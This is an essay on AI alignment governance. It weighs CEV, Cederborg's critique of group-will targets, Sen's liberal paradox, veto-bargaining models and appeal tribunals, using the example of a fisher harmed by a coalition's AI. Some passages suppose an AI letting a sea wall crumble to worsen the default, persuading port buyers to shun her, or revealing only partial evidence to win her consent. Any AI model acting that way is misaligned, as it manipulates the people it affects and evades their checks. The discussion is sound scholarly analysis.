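The Last Judge and the contributors' vote are both forms of editorial power, since they can stop a result but cannot write a new one. But Yudkowsky gives these powers to insiders. The contributors are already in the base, and their programmers designed the procedure and would choose the judge. If the coalition adopted the same checks, people who already helped set the AI's goals could also challenge the outcome, while the fisher could do neither.

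The coalition could appoint an outsider as the Last Judge, since an outsider can also give the required yes-or-no answer. This would give outsiders great power over whether the AI started, but would probably help them little with ordinary grievances. A judge who thought the future good on the whole could hardly reject it because of one closed fishing ground, and would have no say once the AI was running.

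### Catching errors without taking over

Yudkowsky uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate how hard it is to check an AI. He supposes they would have told a superintelligence to promote glorious death in battle. If they had wisely built CEV instead and looked at the result, they would have seen a future without glorious deaths and been tempted to override it. If they had refused to look, they might have missed a design fault that led the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

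The more the builders can see and change, the more errors they can correct, but the easier it is for them to replace humanity's wishes with their own. Yudkowsky suggests a compromise in which one volunteer judges the result and can send out only a 1 to approve it or a 0 to reject it. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the builders learn nothing else. The builders could not then use the volunteer's reaction to steer the next attempt, but they also would not know what had gone wrong and might repeat the mistake.

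The temptation to override is most dangerous in people who could use an override to control everyone else. The fisher would be much less dangerous if she could block only what the AI did to her. She might still abuse that power, for instance by delaying a useful port until somebody paid her, but she could not use it to choose the future of humanity.

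## The case for a personal say over how an AI treats you

If the coalition admitted the fisher to the extrapolation base, she would be one person among more than six billion. Thomas Cederborg thinks this would hardly protect her. In a forum post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he supposes that builders succeed in making an AI that takes its goals from billions of people, and considers the result for Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over the project. The AI would form wishes about how Steve's life should go, with almost no input from him. Cederborg concludes that Steve should oppose the project, even though the AI counts his wishes as much as anyone else's.

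### One voice among billions

Cederborg's simplest example is an AI that always chooses the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer, other things being equal, that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI carries it out. The rule takes no account of how little the majority cares.

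Majorities in ordinary politics have a reason not to persecute minorities. A government that persecuted half its people would risk civil war, and voters who only weakly favored doing so would withdraw their support. A superintelligent AI could persecute the minority without burdening or endangering the majority.

Unlike a majority vote, CEV gives strong wishes more weight than weak ones, so the 49 per cent might be safe under it. But comparing one person's feelings with another's requires a common scale, and a badly chosen scale can give everything to one person. Cederborg examines a method that scores every option for each person, rescales the scores so that everyone's have the same variance, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose each ordinary person finds half the options good and half bad. With the variance set at 1, the gap between good and bad is 2 points. Bob wants one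 option and hates all the rest equally. His scores hardly vary, so the method stretches them until, with N options, his favourite is about √N points above the others.

Eight billion people who all hated Bob's favourite could put at most 16 billion points against it, so Bob wins once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. There can be more options than that because they include every possible design for a successor AI. If a design can give each person anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to set the votes of just two people. CEV need not use this scale, but it must use some scale, and another that sounds fair may have a similar flaw.

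### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

One version of CEV replaces the scale with bargaining. It borrows a procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for a single person unsure which ethical theory is right. In his procedure, delegates for the theories negotiate as if chance would settle the final vote. In the version for humanity, each delegate represents a person, and they bargain as if a lottery would otherwise pick one of them to rule the world.

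With the lottery, the 51 per cent can no longer be sure of winning, and a minority they had ignored would have no reason to spare them if it won the draw. So a majority that barely cared about persecuting anyone would give up the idea.

Unfortunately, the lottery also rewards malice. Cederborg imagines Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to Bill to avoid the risk that he wins, and the worse his plans are, the more they will concede. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and put figures on it. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to each ordinary person and an empty one is worth 0. One per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, which is 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If the other 99 per cent would all choose the good future, an ordinary person can expect this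 from the lottery:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A 1 per cent risk therefore slightly outweighs the whole expected benefit. The ordinary delegates would do better to accept 0 by letting the 1 per cent have the entire future in return for not hurting anyone. By the same calculation, the group's power grows with the harm it wants to do.

| What the 1 per cent would do if one of them ruled | Expected value of the lottery to everyone else | The most that everyone else would give up to avoid it |
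|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and leave others with nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Create an outcome 10 times as bad as the good one is good | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Create an outcome 100 times as bad | −0.01 | 1.01, which is more than the good future is worth |

Bostrom's original procedure rarely runs into this problem, because ethical theories seldom include the aim of harming one another. But some people do want to harm others, such as those who believe that heretics deserve to burn in hell. One commenter on Cederborg's post thought that learning more might change these people's minds. It might for many of them, but the sum depends on the number of people multiplied by the harm they want. If the hell they wanted were 10,000 times as bad, one person in 10,000 would be enough to produce the same total.

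Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start the bargaining from such a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to build CEV. He did not reject the idea of serving humanity's extrapolated wishes. Cederborg argues that removing the lottery just makes a solid majority certain to win again.

### A say over what the AI wants for you

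Cederborg doubts that a better voting rule would solve the problem, because he thinks a group and its members are different kinds of thing. He compares them to a man called Gregg and his cells. Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and have the AI destroy every cell he left behind. An AI that obeyed him would be terrible for the cells, but nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood Gregg. Similarly, an AI could faithfully serve a group and be terrible for someone in it. The AI also can't simply discover what the group wants, because somebody must first choose a rule for settling disagreements, and people disagree about that rule too.

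The comparison is loose, since cells don't want anything and a group's will depends on what its members want. But it shows that an AI doing what humanity wants guarantees nothing to any particular human. Simpson (2017) finds a similar gap in Pettit's theory. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* argues, much as Kolodny does, that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual.

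Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about her. He focuses on the AI's goals because he doubts that rules could restrain a clever AI that already wanted to hurt someone. It would look for ways around the rules, and if it could not hurt that person directly, it could attack whatever the person cared about.

He also argues that no AI that serves a group's will can give people this influence. His example is Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change Dave so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, they disagree about nothing else, and the change would have no side effects. Nobody thinks it would violate Dave's rights, and nobody has a view about personal autonomy or about whether the AI should obey the group. An AI that serves the group's will must change Dave,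 but one that gives him a real say over its preferences about him must leave him alone, so no design can do both in every case.

The argument is valid, but it relies on some unusual assumptions. Real people do care about autonomy, and an AI following their extrapolated wishes might leave Dave's hands alone. Cederborg accepts that the two kinds of AI would sometimes behave alike. The example shows that under a group's will, Dave keeps his habit only as long as enough other people want him to have the choice, which republicans would liken to living under a kindly master.

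Cederborg calls this personal say necessary for safety but not sufficient. Without it, he says, Steve has no reason to expect that the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him. This seems too strong, since Steve might know enough about what other people want that he could reasonably think most of them wish him no harm. The republican argument gives a better reason to call the say necessary, because it does not depend on predicting that anyone will be cruel. Steve is dominated if others alone decide what the AI wants for him, even if they decide kindly.

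Seth Herd, a commenter on the post, agreed that such proposals deserve study but thought developers would first build AIs that follow instructions, so he wanted researchers to examine those first. Cederborg replied that whoever controlled an obedient AI might later use it to build one that served humanity's will, which is the order Arbital recommends.

### Before the AI has made up its mind

A personal say resembles editorial power because one person can use it without winning over a majority. Dave does not need six billion people to agree with him to keep his habit. His say is also limited to his own affairs, so he cannot use it to choose humanity's future.

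But unlike an editor, who works on an article somebody has already written, a person with a say over how an AI treats her can influence what the writer sets out to do. Suppose the fisher wins an appeal and the AI must keep her fishing ground open. An AI that still wanted her off the coast could obey the ruling but persuade every buyer in the port to stop taking her fish. She would have to appeal again, and the AI could probably find new methods faster than she could find lawyers to challenge them. If she had been able to keep the AI from having that goal, she would have had nothing to appeal against. Pettit's constitutional constraints also act in advance, but they forbid certain measures without restricting the government's motives.

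This makes a personal say partly authorial, since someone who helps decide an AI's goals helps write them. It covers less than a place in the base, which gives a person a tiny influence over everything, but it is much stronger within its limits. It also requires less of the person than contestation does. Pettit's challengers must give reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, while Dave doesn't have to defend knuckle-cracking to anyone.

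But a personal say cannot replace an appeal. An AI might adopt only goals about the fisher that she approves and still misjudge what they require. It might also have no goals about her and ruin her by accident. Cederborg gives no exact test of when influence is "meaningful" and admits that some designs would be hard to classify. The builders would also have to decide whether to ask the fisher herself or an extrapolated version of her, who might approve things she would refuse.

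### When personal choice defeats a unanimous wish

Dave's case sets one person against everyone else. Economists have known since 1970 that giving people control over their own affairs can also conflict with what everyone wants, including the people who have the control. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you would like pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see them white. Sen turned this thought into a very weak condition and showed that no rule for making social choices can always satisfy it together with two others:

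- The rule must work whatever people happen to prefer.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must not choose the other. This is the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each have the final word between at least one pair of options.

Sen proved this with an example involving one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people he called Prude and Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather see Prude forced to read it.

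| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man can choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd would rather read it, which rules out "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it, which rules out "Prude reads it". The only remaining option is "Lewd reads it", but the Pareto principle rules that out too, because both men prefer "Prude reads it".

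This is awkward for an AI that is supposed to act where people's wishes agree. Both men agree that Prude should read the book, yet an AI that respected each man's control over his own reading would have to act against that shared wish. Cederborg asks for influence rather than the final word, so the proof does not strictly apply to his proposal. But if Dave lacks the final word, billions of people who dislike his habit could still outweigh him. The more a personal say protects someone, the closer it comes to Sen's condition. Cederborg has already given up on serving the group's will, so he can accept this result to protect individuals.

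### Ways out of the paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* recounts how the argument over Sen's proof continued into the 1990s. One way out is to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer the result. The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out a weaker form of personal control that allows such contracts and is consistent with the Pareto principle. Trading would be much safer here than under the lottery, because Bill could not threaten to have the AI hurt people who controlled its preferences about them. But someone poor or frightened might sell her say for very little, and a republican would want to know whether she could get it back.

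Sen suggested limiting the Pareto principle, so that a unanimous wish might carry less authority when it rests on meddling. Lewd's wish that Prude read the book is about Prude's life. Prude agrees only to keep the book from Lewd, so perhaps his agreement shouldn't turn Lewd's wish into an instruction. Robert Nozick proposed a related solution, in which people first exercise their rights and society then chooses among the remaining options. An AI built this way would first follow each person's wishes about their own affairs, then consult the group about the rest.

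Another possible solution is to remove the meddling. Julian Blau showed that the paradox needs "nosy" preferences, which concern other people's choices as well as one's own. Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's choices. A commenter on Cederborg's post proposed a similar approach for AI. Before the delegates start bargaining, any wish to make other people worse off by those people's own standards would be deleted. Someone's wish for Dave to stop cracking his knuckles would still count, but not a wish for him to suffer.

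Cederborg answered that harmful wishes take too many forms for anyone to list. George, another of his characters, doesn't want heretics to suffer as such. He feels that the universe would be a little better if they all received a particular treatment, which happens to be horrific. The filter would let this wish through, and the wish would still give George's delegate an advantage in the bargaining. Cederborg would rather extrapolate people like George honestly and give their targets a say than adjust the extrapolation until George seems harmless.

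Christian List, in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004), argues that republican freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox. He adds that republicans cannot easily escape the paradox by assuming that people have convenient preferences. If Dave is safe only because his neighbours happen not to be nosy, he depends on their staying that way, as in the example of the kindly master.

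Developers often train language models by asking people to compare the models' answers and rewarding the kind of answer those people prefer. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Sen's theorem to this method and concluded that no democratic procedure could train one model to respect every user's private preferences. He recommended that developers disclose how they combine people's judgements, and that they build models for particular groups of users.

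Mishra's illustration does not produce the paradox. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. Both prefer "complicated" to "fascist". The second rater has the final word between "not fascist" and "complicated", and prefers "not fascist". The model can therefore consistently choose "not fascist". It is also hard to see why one rater should have a private say over a statement that the model makes to everyone. The theorem still holds, but it applies only where people must share a single outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalised models among the later alternatives to pooling everyone's judgements, along with methods that state openly how they combine those judgements. Personalising works when a chatbot can give two users different answers, but not when an AI's decision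 affects something they share, such as the sea.

### Is the sea the fisher's business?

Suppose the AI adopts the goal of restoring fish stocks along the whole coast and closes the fisher's ground as a result. The goal doesn't mention her, so she has no say over it if a personal say covers only preferences that refer to her by name or description. That test would also be easy to evade. An AI that wanted to be rid of her could adopt a goal about wooden boats under six metres on her beach, where hers was the only one.

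A better test might be whether the AI would still have the goal if she did not exist. The rule about small wooden boats would have no purpose without her, so it is about her, while the plan to restore the fish would stay the same. This test identifies an AI that is targeting her, but it does not help her against an indifferent one, even though losing her fishing ground harms her just as much either way.

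Sen's condition sets a similar limit. As Mishra explains it, a person should have the final word between two options only if the options differ solely in features private to her. By this test, the fisher could have the final word on the colour of their own walls but not on whether the sea is closed, because other people fish there too, and others want to eat the fish or see them recover.

The boundary could instead include everything that affects her, or everything she cares about strongly enough. But then several people would have a say over the same things. Cederborg gives an example with two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Ancient builders took the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither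 wishes anyone harm, and neither demand mentions a human being, but the AI cannot satisfy both. Cederborg used the case to show that ignoring people's demands about one another would not remove every conflict. The case also shows how little a narrow personal say may cover, since neither man would control the stones, which may matter more to him than anything the AI could do to his house.

Cederborg seems to accept a narrow boundary. He suggests giving Steve a say over demands that refer only to Steve, and he recognises that Steve cannot control everything he cares about without coming into conflict with other people. But he warns that an AI could hurt Steve through the things Steve cares about, and a narrow boundary leaves many of those things outside Steve's control. The fisher could stop the AI from adopting plans for her mind, her body and probably her home, but she could not protect her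 living, which depends on water and fish she shares with other people. If each of them could veto plans for the sea, any one of them could stop the rest from saving it.

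## What a veto secures and what it does not

How much the fisher should want a veto over plans for the sea depends on what happens after somebody uses it.

The standard way to study this grew out of American school budgets. In many districts, officials proposed a budget and local voters could only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, assumed that the officials want to spend as much as possible and know what voters will accept. If voters reject the budget, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they would like best, because only the officials may propose one.

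### One proposal and one veto

The same reasoning applies to one proposer with a definite goal and one person with a veto. Suppose a scale measures how built-up the fisher's coast is. Zero is a bare beach, and higher numbers mean jetties, breakwaters and eventually a port. Below zero, the sea is eroding the land. The fisher wants a small harbour, at 3, and the AI wants a container port, at 8. Each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The AI makes a single proposal, and if the fisher rejects it, the default takes effect.

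She accepts a proposal *x* if it is at least as close to 3 as the default *D* is, that is, if |*x* − 3| ≤ |*D* − 3|. These points form an interval centred on 3, with the default at one end. If the interval includes 8, the AI proposes 8 and she accepts it. Otherwise the AI proposes the acceptable point nearest to 8.

| Default | What she would accept | Result | Her distance from 3 under the default | Her distance from 3 under the result |
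|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (she already has her harbour) | Only 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (an old jetty) | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (a bare beach) | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 (storms are destroying the village) | −3 to 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

With the default at 1, the veto serves her well, since 5 is closer to her ideal than the halfway compromise of 5.5. But she gains nothing by agreeing, because the AI's offer leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing, and the AI keeps the whole benefit of the deal. She does better than the default only in the bottom row, where a port is less bad for her than a flood. Her veto makes no difference there, because the AI would have built the same port without it.

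### Who sets the default

As a low default moves further from what the fisher wants, the result moves equally far towards what the AI wants, until at a default of −2 the AI gets its full port. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will vote for a new one that every voter considers too expensive.

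A weaker veto can therefore leave people better off. Suppose the typical voter wants school spending of 3 and the officials want 8. If no money can be raised without a vote, the default is 0 and the officials can get up to 6. If the law lets them raise 2 without asking anyone, the default becomes 2 and they can get at most 4. The voters have lost part of their veto, but the officials can no longer threaten to close the schools. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan to make American federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Congress would never let some of these programmes lapse, so their agencies might get more money.

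They also saw a way to test the theory in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916. If the theory is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should spend more today, other things being equal.

The delegates who bargained under the lottery, in which a cruel person might win the world, faced similar pressure. The danger for the fisher is that the AI might control the default as well as the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the default and the proposer cannot change it. But an AI that maintained the sea wall could move the default from 1 to −2 by letting the wall crumble before proposing the port. A veto worth having would need a default that the coalition could not worsen, such as the coast as it stood on a particular date, with the wall kept in repair.

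### A veto, a share and a right to propose

On this line, a veto serves the fisher better than an equal half-share in the decision whenever the default lies within 2.5 of her ideal. A place in the extrapolation base would give her far less than a half-share. If the AI simply averaged her ideal of 3 with six billion ideals of 8, the result would differ from 8 by less than a billionth. CEV is not a simple average, but her influence on this question would probably be about as small. Considering only what happens to her beach, she should prefer the veto unless the default is very bad.

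But a veto cannot correct a false negative. If the AI never considers a small harbour, she keeps her rotting jetty. She would be helped more by a right to make a proposal that the AI could only accept or refuse. The AI would rather accept anything up to 15 than keep the default of 1, so she could propose 3, which is exactly what she wants, and the AI would accept.

The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature usually has more power over lawmaking than the president, because it writes the bills and the president can only accept or block them. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) applies the same reasoning to the European Union. Under a procedure introduced in 1987, the elected European Parliament made the last proposal to the Council of Ministers, which represents the national governments. The Maastricht treaty reversed these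 roles in some areas, so that the Council made a final offer that the Parliament could only accept or reject. On this reading, the Parliament gained a veto but lost the more valuable power to make the last proposal. Tsebelis calls this reading very simplified, and others dispute it.

### When many people hold a veto

If two people each have a veto, one wanting 3 and the other wanting 9, and the default is 5, the first will accept anything from 1 to 5 and the second anything from 5 to 13. The two ranges meet only at 5, so no proposer can change the default. Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players* that it then makes no difference who controls the agenda.

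How widely people's wishes differ matters more here than how many people hold vetoes. If people who want 3 and 9 already hold vetoes, a third veto for someone who wants 6 blocks nothing further. Tsebelis calls such a person "absorbed". A village of fishers who wanted much the same thing could all hold vetoes and block little more than one fisher would. Vetoes for all eight billion people would block far more, because their wishes differ much more widely.

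*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a proposed repair for the bargaining version of CEV that would let delegates choose only among actions that make nobody worse off, which in effect gives everyone a veto. Cederborg replies that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone will be worse off, so the delegates would have no options left. This could happen with only two people, if one is a heretic and the other is so convinced that heretics must suffer that he would rather have no AI than one that spared them.

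This does not follow from the model alone. If the default were 1 instead of 5, the people at 3 and 9 would both accept anything between 1 and 5, and nearly everyone would presumably want an AI to deflect an asteroid. But Cederborg's claim is about real people, some of whom care who deflects the asteroid as well as whether it is deflected, and one objector among billions would be enough to block it. His point about inaction raises another problem, because if an AI also wrongs someone by doing nothing, the default itself breaks the rule, and whoever chooses the default decides whose objection will not count.

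Deadlock can also do harm. The European Union's governments once made decisions by unanimity. After they accepted majority voting in 1987, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Tsebelis declines to call blocking change good or bad in general, because that depends on whether the default is worth keeping.

Deadlock also does not stop everyone from acting. Tsebelis argues that when lawmakers are too divided to change a law, judges can interpret it much as they like, because the lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them. He says this is why the American Supreme Court could lead the way on school desegregation. If people around the world could block every new rule for the AI, the AI might gain similar freedom in interpreting the existing ones.

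### Hearings, referrals and delays

The coalition might offer the fisher something weaker than a veto. A hearing alone leaves the result at 8 unless it changes the AI's information or goals. A right to refer the plan back makes the AI reconsider, but it may then proceed. A referral is worth more the harder it is to override. An American president's veto blocks a bill unless two-thirds of each chamber of Congress vote to pass it again, so it works only as a referral when the bill has that much support.

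The power to delay is stronger if the proposer is in a hurry. If waiting a year is as bad for the AI as moving one step from its ideal, it will settle for 7 to avoid the wait. With the default at 1, the outcome would then be 7 if the fisher can delay, 5 if the fisher has a veto and 3 if the fisher has a right to propose. An appeal has no fixed place in this order, since its strength depends on who hears it.

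Even a hearing can give someone the power to delay. Under the European Union's consultation procedure, the Council must wait for the Parliament's opinion but need not follow it. *The Power to Delay* (Kardasheva, 2009) examined all 925 proposals that completed this procedure between May 1999 and April 2007, and found that the Parliament could influence the outcome substantially by making the Council wait. Its success depended on the type of issue, on support from the European Commission, and on whether it could link its opinion to other laws over which it had more power, an option the fisher would not have.

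Britain's House of Lords has no veto over most laws, but it has sometimes stopped one by delaying it until an election. A recent bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales also failed after peers delayed it. The House of Commons passed the bill in 2025 with a majority of 23. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that a group of peers then tabled hundreds of amendments and the bill ran out of time, which led to accusations of deliberate obstruction. When an almost identical bill came back in September 2026, the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, though the delay may not have changed anyone's mind (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

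Delay would put little pressure on an AI that could wait. If the system planned for centuries, building its port a year late might hardly matter to it, while the fisher might need her breakwater before winter.

A real veto can have effects well before anyone uses it. The European Parliament must consent to any treaty that admits a new member state, but it votes at the very end and has no formal role in setting the negotiating terms. The Loop's *How the European Parliament can shape enlargement* describes how Parliament passes early resolutions announcing what it would refuse. Parliament once withheld consent to an agreement with Turkey while pressing for constitutional reforms on human rights. In Pettit's terms, Parliament turned interventional control into inhibitory control.

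### What the line leaves out

Real proposers rarely know what the other side will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who is unsure which offers would be vetoed and can propose a menu of options. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the proposer does best to offer a wide choice, and the veto holder often gets exactly what she wants. Part of a veto's value therefore comes from keeping one's limits private. An AI that could extrapolate the fisher's wishes would know her limits precisely, so Romer and Rosenthal's assumption may fit it better than it fits a school board.

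They also assumed a single vote. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), the proposer can keep making new offers until the other side accepts one, which is then final. The fisher would have to refuse every bad offer, because the AI would need only one acceptance.

The AI might also persuade her to accept its proposal. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) model a proposer who decides what evidence the veto holder will see. When the two are likely to disagree enough, the proposer gains by revealing only part of the truth.

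A fisher who knows that the AI chooses its proposals carefully may trust none of them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which each policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the approver, and the default is worth 0 to both. The values of *x* are random with an average of 1, so a policy picked by chance should benefit both sides. But if the approver can never check what is on offer, the proposer will pick the policy with the highest *x*. With three policies available, the highest *x* averages 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83, and the approver should still accept. A fourth policy raises that average to about 2.08, which is above 2, so she should refuse.

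If the fisher has some chance of understanding the proposal, the proposer behaves better, but much of her distrust remains. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she understands, the proposer offers something good for both sides 84 per cent of the time, yet only 34 per cent of proposals pass. An AI would have far more than eight options, and she might understand very few of its plans. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can gain if she is more likely to be well informed, so an independent adviser could make her veto much more useful.

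In the model, a veto's value also depends only on its results. Suppose the six billion come to love small harbours, and the AI's own ideal moves to 3 on the line. It will now build what the fisher wants whether or not she has a veto, so the veto is worth nothing in the model. Republicans would still value it highly, because it makes the AI need her permission instead of leaving her to depend on the permission of a kindly master.

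The table's bottom row covers two cases that republicans would distinguish. In the first, storms are destroying the village and the AI will help only in return for a port. The AI drives a very hard bargain, but it does not interfere with her in Pettit's sense. In the second, the AI itself would tear down the sea wall whenever she refused, which is interference. The default is −3 and she agrees to the port in both cases, but in the second she is dominated even though she holds a veto.

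## Who judges a challenge, by what standard and when

A veto needs no judge, because whoever holds it can refuse without giving a reason. If the coalition gives the fisher an appeal instead, somebody has to decide whether her complaint is valid. Pettit says that contesting a decision by argument requires shared reasons, transparency and a trusted impartial forum. He was writing about a government and its citizens, and each condition is harder to meet when an AI serves six billion people and acts on two billion others. Timing also matters more with an AI, because it might do something permanent before anyone could object.

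### Whose reasons count

Suppose the AI closes the fisher's ground and gives protecting the fish as its reason. On Pettit's account, she has three possible replies. She can say that the community does not recognise this reason as relevant, that the reason does not support the closure, or that the closure exceeds the brief the community gave the AI.

Appealing to the AI's brief would rarely help her, because the coalition has told the AI to act on the extrapolated wishes of the coalition's own members. She could win only by showing that the AI had misread those wishes, so she would win fewer appeals as it got better at reading them. She would have a good case if the six billion in fact wanted her village left alone, but none if they wanted a port there, however much she lost.

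Her other arguments depend on what the six billion accept as relevant. They may well accept that it is bad to ruin a poor village. But suppose her neighbours believe that a family has a claim to the water its grandparents fished, and nobody in the coalition has ever thought so. Pettit would exclude that belief as an ideal that only some people hold. If everyone in the coalition loves wild coastlines, their ideal would count as a shared reason, only because the people who disagree are outside the community.

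The German philosopher Rainer Forst starts from the person who has to live with a decision. In *The Right to Justification*, he argues that people owe one another reasons for how they treat each other, and that nobody should be able to "reciprocally and generally" reject those reasons. In *The Justification of Basic Rights*, Forst (2017) explains that reciprocity means nobody may demand something she denies to others, or impose on them views, interests or values that do not generalise. Generality means that everyone a norm is supposed to bind must have an equal part in justifying it.

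Under this standard, the fisher could object if the AI closed her waters but left similar waters open to the coalition's boats. A love of wild coastlines would no longer justify moving her. She could also object to being left out of the extrapolation base, because the six billion insist that the AI consider their wishes but deny her the same. But if she would want other villages to stop fishing a stock that was about to collapse, reciprocity means she cannot reject the same rule for her own village.

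Besch, in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, objects that the standard is "viciously regressive" because Forst builds it on an idea of reasonableness. Roughly, a tribunal could not tell whether the fisher's objection was reasonable without already knowing which demands people may reasonably refuse, and the standard was supposed to settle that. Courts routinely use precedent to apply words like "reasonable", so a tribunal may still be able to work, but the standard leaves a great deal to its members' judgement.

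The coalition could not adopt Forst's standard for its tribunal without the rest of his theory. He applies the strict test only to the basic rules that give people their standing. Ordinary laws need only come out of a fair process of argument, and a fishing quota is probably an ordinary law. Forst would therefore give the fisher a part in making the quota but would not guarantee that she could accept the result. He also denies that other people may settle her basic status "without the possibility of [her] involvement". He leaves open who counts as a member of a political order, but his reasoning concerns everyone subject to one, and the fisher is clearly subject to the AI.

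In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) thinks he and Forst disagree less than Forst supposes. Pettit says the weaker party is naturally the one who can tell whether people pass his test of looking one another in the eye. He notes that Forst would give the worst off a "qualified veto-right" when an arrangement violates their basic standing as equals. The fisher would then not have to win over the six billion, but because the veto is qualified, somebody would still have to decide whether her basic standing is at stake.

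### Five possible judges

The coalition might ask its own extrapolated members to hear the appeal. They would know everything relevant, including how much the fisher stood to lose. But the AI has already consulted them, and asking them the same question again will produce the same answer. The appeal makes sense only if the AI asks them a different question, such as whether the fisher could reasonably reject the plan. Wiser and better-informed people might answer honestly against their own interests, but she would depend entirely on their honesty.

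The AI could judge the appeal faster and more cheaply than anyone else, but if it closed her ground because it misunderstood what the catch means to her village, it would bring the same misunderstanding to the appeal, and so would a second copy. Forst also thinks it is not enough for one side to judge its own conduct justifiable. In a phrase Pettit quotes, it "has to justify itself discursively" to the other.

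The AI could instead model the two billion outsiders, work out what they would object to if they knew more, and drop any plan they would reject. This amounts to a second extrapolation base rather than a modest procedural right, because the AI would extrapolate outsiders' wishes just as it does members'. It would choose a plan based on members' wishes and use outsiders' wishes only to decide whether to reject it. Arbital gives the project's contributors a similar up-or-down vote, but in addition to a place in the main base, which the outsiders would not have.

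A coalition that did this could no longer say that outsiders' wishes were too hard to discover. It would have to explain why outsiders could block plans but not help choose them, even though it had already worked out what they wanted. It would also face the familiar problem of how much one person's objection should count. If the AI merged two billion people's objections into one answer, the fisher would have a two-billionth share in it, but if it let a single objection block a plan, everyone would have a veto.

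Arbital's design stops the contributors' vote from influencing the plan in advance. Outsiders should want their likely objections to influence it in advance. If the six billion people's extrapolated wishes took those objections into account, outsiders would have inhibitory control over the plan as well as the power to stop it.

An extrapolated fisher might also accept a port that the living fisher would fight. Pettit thinks democracy selects certain protections because they make people free, and he suspects Forst thinks they make people free because democracy selected them. An accurately calculated objection might replace a real one on Pettit's view, but not on the view he attributes to Forst. But Pettit also thinks people must share control over whoever makes their laws, and the living fisher has no control when an AI only models her.

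A jury of living outsiders, drawn by lot, could hear the challenger in person. They would know what it is like to live under an AI that other people direct, and she could argue with them and correct their mistakes. But they would understand the AI's plans much less well than the AI does. Like the coalition's judges, they would also have an interest in the result, and they might block whatever the coalition wanted.

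The usual remedy for bias on both sides is a neutral third party, but no human is neutral here because everyone is either in the coalition or outside it. The closest substitute is a panel with equal numbers from each side and a chair both accept, as states often use in arbitration. A separately built AI could advise the panel, provided the coalition's AI had not designed it. The panel might still deadlock, and the fisher would need to know whether the plan would go ahead in that case.

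### Seeing what the AI aims at

An AI could put its reasons on record, as Pettit would have officials do, but the panel would need to know whether those were its real reasons. The coalition could also publish the AI's design, but the design would describe what the builders meant the AI to want, and training may have produced something different.

Interpretability researchers try to read an AI's reasoning from its internal workings. Anthropic's team long hoped to understand its models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such a complete account has proved difficult. The team now focuses on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

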